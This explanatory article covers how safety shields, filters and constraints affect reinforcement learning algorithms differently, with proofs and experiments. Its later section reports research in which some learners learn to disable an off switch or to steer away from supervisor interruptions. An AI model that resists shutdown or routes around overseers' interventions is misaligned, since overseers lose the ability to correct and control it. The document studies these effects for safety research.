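# Why the performance cost of safety constraints varies across reinforcement learning algorithms

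## What a safety constraint costs, and which learners pay it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds restrictions on what the program may do, such as requiring that a drone never touch a building or that a water tank never overflow. In experiments, the same restriction can leave one algorithm's performance unchanged, severely reduce another's, and improve a third's. A drop in performance under a restriction may therefore come from the algorithm, or from how an engineer combined it with the safety mechanism, rather than from the restriction itself.

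### The learning problem

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In each state, a deterministic policy selects one action, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action.

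The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

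Value-based learners estimate action values and pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the best-known of them, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves toward a new target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action a′ estimated to be best in the next state. The deep Q-network (DQN) applies the same idea with a neural network instead of a table.

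Policy-gradient learners adjust the policy itself. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

so that an action followed by a high return becomes more probable (α is again a step size). The return G depends on everything that happened after the action, which makes this signal noisy. Actor-critic learners reduce the noise by training a value estimate, the critic, alongside the policy, the actor, and using the critic's judgment in place of the raw return. With a deterministic policy over continuous actions, such as a motor torque, the update takes another form: the slope of the critic's estimate shows in which direction to shift the action, and the actor moves that way.

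The algorithm families overlap. The October 2026 review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* classes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as an actor-critic method because it trains a value estimate as well as a policy. But PPO's update is still a policy gradient computed on fresh data, which makes it very similar to REINFORCE for questions about safety constraints.

### Three distinctions that run together

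"Value-based or policy-gradient" is only one of the ways in which these learners differ. An on-policy learner can use only data that its current policy produced. An off-policy learner can also use data from older policies, from other programs or from people. The learned policy, finally, may be deterministic or stochastic. The common algorithms mix these properties:

| Learner | What it adjusts | Data | Learned policy |
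|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | action values | on-policy | usually stochastic |
| Q-learning, DQN | action values | off-policy | deterministic |
| REINFORCE, PPO | policy | on-policy | stochastic |
| Twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) | policy, through a critic | off-policy | deterministic |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | policy, through a critic | off-policy | stochastic |

Sarsa is a near twin of Q-learning whose target uses the action the learner actually takes next, instead of the best-looking one.

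DQN and PPO differ in all three properties, so if a constraint hurts PPO more, comparing the two cannot show which property was responsible. Comparing Sarsa with Q-learning comes closer to isolating the effect of how data is used. Comparing TD3 with SAC comes closer to isolating the effect of policy type, although SAC's objective also rewards random actions.

The maximum in the Q-learning update may include forbidden actions unless the implementation excludes them. On-policy learning assumes that the executed actions came from the current policy, which is no longer true when a safety mechanism overrides them. Under some constraints, the best policy chooses randomly between two actions, which a deterministic policy cannot do.

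### Mechanisms that keep a learner safe

Most mechanisms start from a safe action set, the actions that the mechanism allows in a given state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) counts an action as safe only if every state it might lead to still offers a way of staying safe. Identifying safe actions therefore requires looking ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-liter tank whose inflow valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds while up to 2 liters a second flow in. The paper's mechanism forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. A verifier must also forbid any action it cannot prove safe, so the set may exclude harmless actions.

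A shield uses a model of the task to block or replace unsafe actions before they reach the environment. It can give the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from, or check the action the learner proposes and override it if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues named these arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding, and later work often shortens the names to pre- and post-shielding. But *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses "post-shield" to mean a shield added after training, so its finding that pre-shielded agents did better concerns when the shield is introduced.

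An action mask implements the "before" arrangement inside the learner. For a stochastic policy, it sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. For a value-based learner, it limits the search for the highest value estimate to allowed actions.

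Replacement and projection implement the "after" arrangement. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Action projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. If a policy proposes a throttle of 0.9 and the limit is 0.6, projection executes 0.6, while replacement might execute 0.1 or a full brake. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which many discrete action spaces lack. For example, "turn left" is no nearer to "brake" than to "accelerate".

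The constrained MDP works differently. It gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and the learner must solve

maximize expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

for some budget d. Algorithms for this problem, many of which put an adjustable price on cost (the Lagrangian method), need no model of the dangers. They discover them by experience, which means that they commit violations during training, and the limit holds for the average and not for each single step.

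The type of policy can affect how much reward a safety constraint takes away. In a one-step example, one action earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, another earns nothing at no cost, and the budget for average cost is 0.5. The best policy chooses each action half the time and earns 5 on average, while a deterministic policy has to take the second action to stay within the budget and so earns 0.

### What the learner records after an override

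After each step the learner stores a learning tuple: state, action, reward and next state. When a mechanism has overridden the proposed action, there are two candidates for the "action" entry. Suppose a drone beside a building proposes to fly east, the shield sends it north instead, and the step earns −0.1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

- the proposed action with the reward received: (s, east, −0.1, s′);
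- the executed action with the same reward: (s, north, −0.1, s′);
- the proposed action with a penalty for the intervention, say −1: (s, east, −1.1, s′);
- both of the last two, as separate tuples.

Recent advice tends to favor training on the executed action rather than the one the learner proposed. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) recommend this because an override otherwise disturbs the association between an action and its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice for training a critic. Krasowski and colleagues think the choice depends on the learner. They expect on-policy learners to do better with the proposed action, because the executed action did not come from the current policy. Off-policy learners routinely train on such actions, but for on-policy learners they are a problem.

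Recording the proposed action is also accurate if the mechanism is treated as part of the environment, where proposing east leads north. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares this view with one that treats the projection as part of the policy. It proves that under mild assumptions the optimal values are the same, but the gradients that drive learning differ. The choice of which action to record can therefore change how close a learner gets to the best attainable result without changing that result.

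In an early experiment, the way a learner and its shield communicated affected whether the learner found the optimal path. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a Q-learner behind a shield in a 15-by-9 gridworld with a moving opponent. The learner submitted either one action or a ranked list of three, and its unsafe proposals received either a penalty or the reward for the action that the shield executed. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the optimal path. All versions used the same learning algorithm and safety rule, so neither can explain the difference. This was one small task, and it does not settle whether penalties are harmful, since a penalty improved training in the control tasks that Krasowski and colleagues tested.

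### Splitting the cost in two

The measured cost of a safety constraint is a learner's return without the constraint minus its return with it. Language model researchers call this kind of cost an "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterward. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* extends the term to any added cost of aligning a system, including effort and delay, and notes that the performance part can be negative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

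Two further quantities help to explain a measured cost. The constraint gap is the best possible return without the constraint minus the best possible return with it. The learner shortfall is the best possible return in a given setting minus the return that the learner reaches there. Since each return equals the best possible one minus the shortfall, subtraction gives

measured cost = constraint gap + (shortfall with the constraint − shortfall without it)

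The constraint gap depends only on the task and the constraint, and it cannot be negative because a constraint only removes options. The term in brackets depends on the learner and can be positive or negative.

Take a task whose best possible return is 100 without a constraint and 90 with it, so that the constraint gap is 10.

| | Return without constraint | Return with constraint | Shortfall without | Shortfall with | Measured cost |
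|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 95 | 88 | 5 | 2 | 10 + (2 − 5) = 7 |
| Learner B | 80 | 85 | 20 | 5 | 10 + (5 − 20) = −5 |

The same constraint lowers learner A's score by 7 points and raises learner B's by 5. B's gain means that it was performing badly without the constraint. It doesn't make B the better choice, since A scores higher in both settings.

The difference between the two measured costs, here 12 points, is the interaction between learner and constraint. The constraint gap cancels out of this difference, so an experimenter can measure the interaction without knowing the best possible return with or without the constraint, which nobody knows outside small problems. However, the experimenter cannot tell from the returns alone how much of any single learner's cost was inevitable.

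The identity holds only if every return is measured the same way. If the constrained learner trains with a penalty for interventions, its score must exclude that penalty. The two "best possible" returns must also be maxima over all policies, so that if a learner cannot represent the best policy, its shortfall includes the resulting loss.

### How a constraint can help

A constraint reduces the shortfall when it removes exploration that would have taught the learner nothing useful. Suppose a reward lies ten moves away and only one of the four moves available at each step is right. Random exploration finds the right sequence about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). If a shield removes two fatal moves at every step, random exploration finds it about once in 1,024 attempts (2¹⁰). The shield doesn't remove the best path, so the constraint gap is zero and the whole improvement comes from faster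 learning.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) reports a large benefit of this sort in the arcade game Pac-Man. A Q-learner lost 500 points whenever a ghost caught it and gained 500 for clearing the maze. Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, it averaged −359.6 points without a shield and 535.3 with one, and its share of wins rose from 4% to 84%. By the definition above, the shield's measured cost was about −895 points. The experiment favors the shield partly because the scores come from training, so they include the times the unshielded learner was caught while it was still learning. The game's scoring also punishes capture, so the best unrestricted player would seldom do what the shield forbids, and the constraint gap is unlikely to have been large.

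The apparent effect of a safety constraint also depends on when in training it is measured. Könighofer and colleagues trained PPO with an action mask, or shield, to fly a simulated delivery drone past a hostile drone. The shielded learner converged in a fraction of the time, but the unshielded one eventually reached a similar reward, so the shield's measured benefit would have been large early in training and almost zero later. More training does not always close the gap. In one task from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also with a pursuing adversary, the unshielded learner never learned to evade it, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

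A second drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates both parts of the identity. Wind could push the drone into a building, and the shield limited the risk of collision over the next 20 steps to 5%, 3% or 0%. With the 5% and 3% limits, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. The unshielded drone could have followed any policy the shield allowed, so its lower reward must reflect a shortfall from the best policy available to it. The 0% limit forced a long detour around the building and lowered the final reward. The learner was masked PPO throughout, so the experiment does not show whether DQN or SAC would have benefited at the same limits.

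Constraints can also increase the shortfall. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states sometimes helps a learner generalize, and that a strict shield may block the exploration that leads to a good policy. Not every constraint has a visible effect. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a DQN in the submarine game Seaquest, its performance did not change.

### Possible sources of a difference

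When a safety constraint reduces measured performance more for one learner than for another, the cause may be the constraint, the learner, how the two are connected, or a flaw in the comparison. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If most of the performance loss comes from the constraint gap, all competent learners should lose about the same amount, and a stricter constraint should make them all lose more. If the loss comes from the learner, it should differ between algorithms even when each has the mechanism and learning tuple that suit it best. If it comes from the connection, it should change when an experimenter keeps the same learner and safe action set and changes only the tuple, or replaces a projection with a mask. Differences caused by a flawed comparison, such as one with too few training runs or careful tuning for only one algorithm, shrink or disappear in a better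 experiment.

Several of these can be true of the same result. The identity separates the constraint gap from everything else, but the learner and the connection both act through the shortfall, so the identity can't separate their effects. That takes an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

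## A proof that a safety filter need not reduce final performance

If a safety constraint itself causes the loss in performance, every learner that masters the task should lose the same amount. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this in an idealized case. The paper studies safety filters, the robotics term for shields that override unsafe proposed actions. A learner behind an ideal filter can approach the best return that any safe policy achieves, even if it has no information about the filter.

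### The task and the perfect filter

The proof uses an MDP with a failure set F, which contains the states that must never occur, such as a robot touching a wall. The learner must maximize expected return while keeping the probability of ever entering F at exactly zero. This is stricter than the average-cost budget of a constrained MDP.

The authors then define Ω*, the largest set of states within which some policy can stay forever without failing. In this notation, the safe action set is

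A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state lies in Ω*}

A perfect filter φ receives the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) belongs to A_safe(s), whatever action a the learner proposes;
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

Neither condition fixes which safe action takes the place of an unsafe one, so the definition covers both replacement and projection.

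The filtered MDP is the same task with the filter built into the environment. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the environment executes φ(s, a) and returns the resulting reward and next state. The learner records a as its action.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that Ω* is not empty, and that every training episode starts inside it. Rewards must be bounded, and the transition probabilities, rewards and filter must not change over time. (There are also technical conditions on measurability.) Three conclusions follow:

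1. **Safety.** No policy that a learner tries during training can take the system out of Ω*.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on stationary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the best value in the filtered MDP, then the policy and filter together are safe and come within ε of the best safe policy in the original task.

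The claim that filtering "does not degrade asymptotic performance" is relative to the best safe policy, not the best policy overall, so safety can still reduce performance. If the fastest route crosses a forbidden zone, the constraint gap remains, and the theorem shows only that a perfect filter does not widen it.

If two learners each reach the best possible return both with and without the perfect filter, the measured drop in return is therefore the same for both and equals the constraint gap.

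### Why the filtered task has the same optimum

The proof compares the equations that define the best achievable value V in each state. In the safety-critical task, the maximum runs over safe actions:

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. In the filtered task the maximum runs over all actions, but each one passes through the filter:

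V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

with s′ now following from φ(s, a). The filter returns only safe actions, and it can return any of them, because it leaves safe proposals alone. Both maxima therefore run over the same set of executed actions.

For example, suppose accelerating is worth 10, coasting 6 and braking 2, but accelerating is unsafe. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, then proposing to accelerate, coast or brake is worth 2, 6 or 2 respectively. If it replaces accelerating with coasting, the values are 6, 6 and 2. The maximum in both cases is 6, the value of coasting, which is the best safe action.

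Because the discount factor is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two tasks have the same optimal values. The learned policy may still propose unsafe actions, since the filtered task doesn't discourage them, so the guarantee requires the same filter at deployment. With that filter, the policy earns exactly the same return in the original task as it did in the filtered one.

### What an over-cautious filter loses

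The argument fails if the filter also overrides safe actions. If it blocks coasting in the example above, every proposal is worth 2, and no learner can recover the missing 4. This loss is the same for all learners and comes from the filter, but an experimenter who looks only at returns could easily mistake it for an unavoidable effect of the safety requirement.

Engineers often accept more caution than necessary in exchange for a guarantee of safety. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt and colleagues built shields for a controller that must keep a ball bouncing. A tool that gives formal guarantees took 41 hours to produce a shield, and with a coarser division of the state space it could not prove that any safe strategy existed. A method based on sampled simulations produced a shield for that coarser division in just over two minutes. An agent acting at random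 with this shield had no violations in a million test episodes, but the method does not prove that the shield is safe.

If random disturbances give every action some tiny chance of disaster, Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply. The natural remedy is to permit a small probability of failure, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in general no shield can then both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged.

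Their counterexample works like a building with two rooms, one of which the agent enters at random. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the permitted probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room fails half the time, which meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. During any one run, the shield has no evidence of what the policy would have done in the other room. If it allows both fatal actions, it admits the policy that always fails, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that met the limit.

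*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the task. It adds to each state a "safety level", which caps the probability of future failure, and the learner sets a level for each possible next state in advance. In the two-room example, it could assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, which averages to the permitted 0.5. The best policy in this enlarged task is safe and nearly as good as the best safe policy in the original one, and the difference shrinks as the shield's estimates of unavoidable risk improve. The method needs a finite MDP and a known model of the dangers. It also gives the learner a larger problem, which may affect some algorithms more than others.

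### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of safety tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall.

The authors trained SAC with each of two filters, both built around a learned fallback policy that steers away from danger. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. The baselines were SAC without a filter, whose episodes ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm for constrained MDPs. The authors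 ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered learners matched unfiltered SAC, while CPO lagged well behind and needed much longer training to catch up. On Circle, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished clearly ahead of every other method. CPO only matched unfiltered SAC there, even after longer training.

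In Circle, SAC scored higher with the filter than without it. Since a constraint gap cannot be negative, unfiltered SAC must have fallen short of the best policy, even though its learning curve had flattened. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a learner has reached the limit the theorem describes. The constraint gap was probably small in both tasks, because a crash ended the episode and prevented the agent from earning any more reward.

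These experiments do not show that the choice of learner is unimportant, because SAC was the only algorithm tested with a filter. CPO differs from filtered SAC in both its algorithm and its safety mechanism, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of either. The filters also had an advantage because their fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. The violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. The value-based filter's threshold was also selected from several for having the best return and fewest violations.

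### What the theorem leaves open

The optimality theorem assumes a policy that is close to the best one in the filtered task. For example, if SAC comes within 3 points of the filtered optimum, the executed policy is within 3 points of the safe optimum. The theorem does not determine how close SAC will come to the filtered optimum.

The convergence result helps only with algorithms that already have a convergence proof. Oh and colleagues list Q-learning with a table of values, a classic form of actor-critic, and soft policy iteration, the idealized procedure on which SAC is based. For these, conditions such as suitable step sizes and sufficient exploration must still hold with the filter in place, and the filter changes which states the learner explores. DQN, PPO and SAC with ordinary neural networks have no general proof of convergence to the best policy. An algorithm that converges only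 to a locally optimal policy will also converge with the filter, but its return may be far below the best safe return.

The proof does not cover the speed of learning, which is left to future work. Two learners that would eventually perform equally well can therefore show very different measured drops in performance from the filter after any realistic amount of training. Training can also fail even when the optima are equal. Markgraf and colleagues, who proved a similar equality for projection, saw several TD3 runs fail to converge when they treated the projection as part of the policy.

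### Attaching the filter after training

The theorem applies to a policy that trains with the filter in place but has no information about it, not to a policy that trains without a filter and receives one at deployment. Suppose a robot can take a corridor for a reward of 10 or a detour for a reward of 8. The far end of the corridor is unsafe, so a filter turns the robot back halfway, for a reward of 3. A policy trained without the filter chooses the corridor and earns only 3 when the filter is added. A policy trained with the filter learns to take the detour and earns 8. The constraint gap is 2, but adding the filter only at deployment lowers the reward by 7.

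Brorholt and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 on five control tasks: a random walk, the bouncing ball, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They trained each agent ten times. Agents trained with the shield generally outperformed those that received it afterward. In the car-following task, where lower cost is better, agents trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, which was 39% lower than the 11,371 for agents that received it later.

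They then tried to repair the late-shielded car controller by changing how the shield chose among safe actions. When the shield favored low-cost actions, the cost fell by only 5%, to 10,768. When it tried to minimize overrides, their average number fell from 13.5 to 11.4, but the cost rose to 11,791. So most of the loss came from a policy that had learned to rely on behavior the shield forbids, rather than from a poor choice of replacement actions. The task, shield and learning method stayed the same throughout, so the 39% difference comes from how the learner and shield were connected.

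A drone experiment shows that part of this loss can be avoided even without a filter in training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO to fly a simulated drone in a figure-eight, with a maximum score of 250 and five seeds per version.

| Training | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 |
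| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 222.2 | 210.3 |
| Filter, penalty for overrides, safe starting states | 31.2 | 214.1 |

Adding a filter to the plain PPO policy lowered its score by 21.9 points. Training with the filter raised the filtered score by 13.9 points, while training with only a simple penalty for violations raised it by 10.1. The difference of 3.8 is small next to the spread of about 14 points in each of these scores. Some loss was unavoidable because the position limits were 5% tighter than the path the drone had to follow. On a real drone, the filtered scores followed the same pattern, with 263.5 out of a possible 375 for plain training, 311.7 with a penalty for violations and 316.1 with the filter in training.

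The score of 31.2 shows that a policy can come to depend on its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) also reports a marked decline when a filter used in training is removed at deployment.

Two 2026 papers build on the idea of training and deploying with the same filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies it to competitive robot games and calls using the same filter in both stages critical, because the policy learns to avoid strategies that trigger needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO through a filter that is itself still learning, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed filter. The paper notes that its own formal result is not a guarantee for the learned filter.

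Some robots learn from recorded demonstrations, so they cannot easily train with a filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies policies trained this way and points out that a filter added at deployment changes the robot's actions and can lead it into states the demonstrations do not cover. It addresses this by collecting demonstrations of more varied ways to complete the task, so that the robot can still finish after the filter overrides an action.

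## What different learners converge to when their actions are overridden

In the proof by Oh and colleagues, a learner records the action it proposed, so the filter becomes part of the environment. Many implementations record the executed action instead. Different learners can then converge to policies with different returns, however long they train.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for human interventions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. If the learner counts these shutdowns as part of the task, sorting boxes becomes relatively more attractive, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though the owner still wants the outside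 boxes brought in.

In their model, the learner has its own policy π, but the robot executes a mixture:

executed policy = θ I(s) π_INT + (1 − θ I(s)) π

Here π_INT is the policy that takes over, and θ I(s) is the probability that the robot switches to it in state s after an operator presses the stop button. I(s) is between 0 and 1, and θ scales it down. Both are part of the agent, so they do not measure how often people press the button. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the policy that would be best with no further interruptions, even as θ rises toward 1.

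Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it but gains it with a small change. Q-learning's target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whereas Sarsa's uses the next action the agent executes. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption makes the agent execute a different one.

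A task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 shows why Sarsa fails. In the first state, a cautious action gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. A bolder action gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, where an interruption forces a reward of 0 at least half the time. Without interruptions, the bold policy receives 1 at every step, for a return of 2, while the cautious policy's return is 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Interruptions lower the bold policy's return to at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where it is not interrupted, while Q-learning and Safe Sarsa still learn the bold policy.

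### Four objectives that usually agree

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to overrides of any kind. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MDP) adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

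An action mask is one special case of the model. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. It also covers damaged motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware.

Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that a learner might pursue in such a task:

| Objective | What must hold | Learner |
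|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | π has the highest expected return with the overrides in place | evolution strategies |
| Bellman optimality | Q(s, a) = r + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)] | Q-learning |
| Virtual policy value | Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π | virtual Sarsa |
| Empirical policy value | Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A | empirical Sarsa |

For the last three objectives, π must also choose the action with the highest Q in every state. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and move toward those with higher total reward, without using information about individual steps. Virtual Sarsa corresponds to Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa to ordinary Sarsa.

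In an ordinary MDP, P_A equals π, so the two policy-value equations are identical. If a policy already chooses the best action according to its own values, no change in any state can improve it, so it is optimal. The value of its next action is then also the maximum over next actions, so its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. All four objectives therefore lead to an optimal policy.

This agreement no longer holds when actions can be overridden. P_A does not appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or virtual policy value, so their solution is the best policy for the task without overrides. The empirical equation uses P_A for the next action and all later ones, but the learner still chooses its current action as if it could not be overridden. Only reward maximization accounts for overrides of both current and later actions.

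### An example with four learners

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. A detour gives a reward of 5. A corridor gives no reward but leads to a room where the robot can drive fast for a reward of 10, drive slowly for 6, or stop for 3. When the robot proposes to drive fast, a supervisor makes it stop 90% of the time. The learners record executed actions, and there is no discounting.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn that driving fast gives a reward of 10, because they credit the reward of 3 from each forced stop to stopping. They choose the corridor and propose to drive fast, but are forced to stop 90% of the time, so they earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 on average. Empirical Sarsa would also propose driving fast in the room, but it values the corridor at 3.7 and so takes the detour for a reward of 5. Evolution strategies can find the best policy, which is to take the corridor and drive slowly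 for a reward of 6.

| Learner | Return without supervisor | Return with supervisor | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Evolution strategies | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The constraint gap is 4 for every learner. The rest of each learner's measured performance loss is its learner shortfall. Further training will not remove this shortfall, because each learner has already optimized its own objective.

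If Q-learning records the proposed action instead, it learns that proposing to drive fast is worth 3.7, so it proposes driving slowly and earns 6. The algorithm and supervisor are unchanged, so the 2.3 points it lost before came from which action the learning tuple recorded. Langlois and Everitt note that this remedy works only if the override depends solely on the state and the policy's choice in that state. An override that depends on the rest of the policy cannot be treated as part of the environment.

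The example also shows the two responses to overrides that Langlois and Everitt distinguish. A policy can steer toward states where overrides matter less, as empirical Sarsa does by taking the detour. It can also change the actions it proposes so that no override occurs, as evolution strategies do by driving slowly. Reward maximization favors either response if it increases reward, while empirical policy value favors only the first. Bellman optimality and virtual policy value favor neither.

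Empirical Sarsa's two conditions can also contradict each other. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor replaces action 3 with a harmful action only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy is uncertain, action 3 has the highest value, so the policy should choose it with certainty. Once it does, the override takes effect and action 3 no longer has the highest value. No policy satisfies both conditions, so the learner has nothing to converge to.

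### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small tasks that show the practical effect of these objectives. In both, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal.

In Off-Switch, the shortest route runs through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route to press a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky on the direct route gives the agent 5 points, but after drinking it the agent moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to account for this change in its actions and walk around the flask.

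Langlois and Everitt trained four learners on slightly altered versions of the environments, running each learner 15 times. They shrank the whisky grid, and because random wandering does little harm on a small grid, they biased the drunken moves away from the gold. In Off-Switch they added a separate holding cell so that an interruption would depend only on the agent's position, not its history.

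| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

No learner behaved as intended in both tasks. Those that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because in both tasks they chose actions as if none would be overridden. Virtual Sarsa's result in Off-Switch is less stable than it appears in the table. Its average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training, and individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

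A designer can get both desired behaviors from Q-learning by recording the executed action for interruptions and the proposed action for drunken moves. The designer must then decide in advance which changes to its actions the agent should take into account. In a third task, where a supervisor's interventions depended on simulating the agent, the learners again learned different policies, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least reward.

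### Why "on-policy" does not predict the response

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. They trained two deep learners, Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) and A2C (an on-policy actor-critic). A2C learned to press the button in Off-Switch, while Rainbow did not. In Whisky-Gold, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of Rainbow with a Sarsa update avoided it. On their account, an off-policy learner works out the best policy it could follow, while an on-policy learner adapts to the defects of the policy it does follow.

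Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning, even though Langlois and Everitt class it as on-policy because it takes its next action from the current policy instead of searching for a maximum. It differs from empirical Sarsa only in using the next action the policy selects rather than the one the environment executes, and this difference reverses their behavior in both tasks.

The disagreement is partly about what "off-policy" means. Virtual Sarsa could also count as off-policy, since it learns the value of one policy while the robot executes another. But applying the label in that sense requires already knowing which action the update uses, so the label adds no information.

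Two details from Leike and colleagues fit the newer explanation. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the team changed it to update the value of the executed action, "up", instead of the proposed one, "left". The team also kept Rainbow from using three-step returns, because with them it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step return adds up the rewards from three executed actions before using an estimated maximum, so it partly reflects the drunken moves. Rainbow is called a Q-learning method with either setting, so that label isn't enough to predict how a learner will respond to overrides; we also need to know which action it updates and which later actions enter the target.

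### Policy-gradient and deep learners

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a task with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment inverted the policy's preferences, mostly executing actions that had a low probability under the policy. The three value-based learners always proposed the first action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies favored the third action, so the environment was likely to execute the first, and they earned 0.55. REINFORCE earned −0.54 because it divided its probability between the first two actions, and the environment then mostly executed the third.

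REINFORCE thus matched none of the four objectives, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise description of its behavior to later work. The environment was deliberately perverse, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about ordinary shields.

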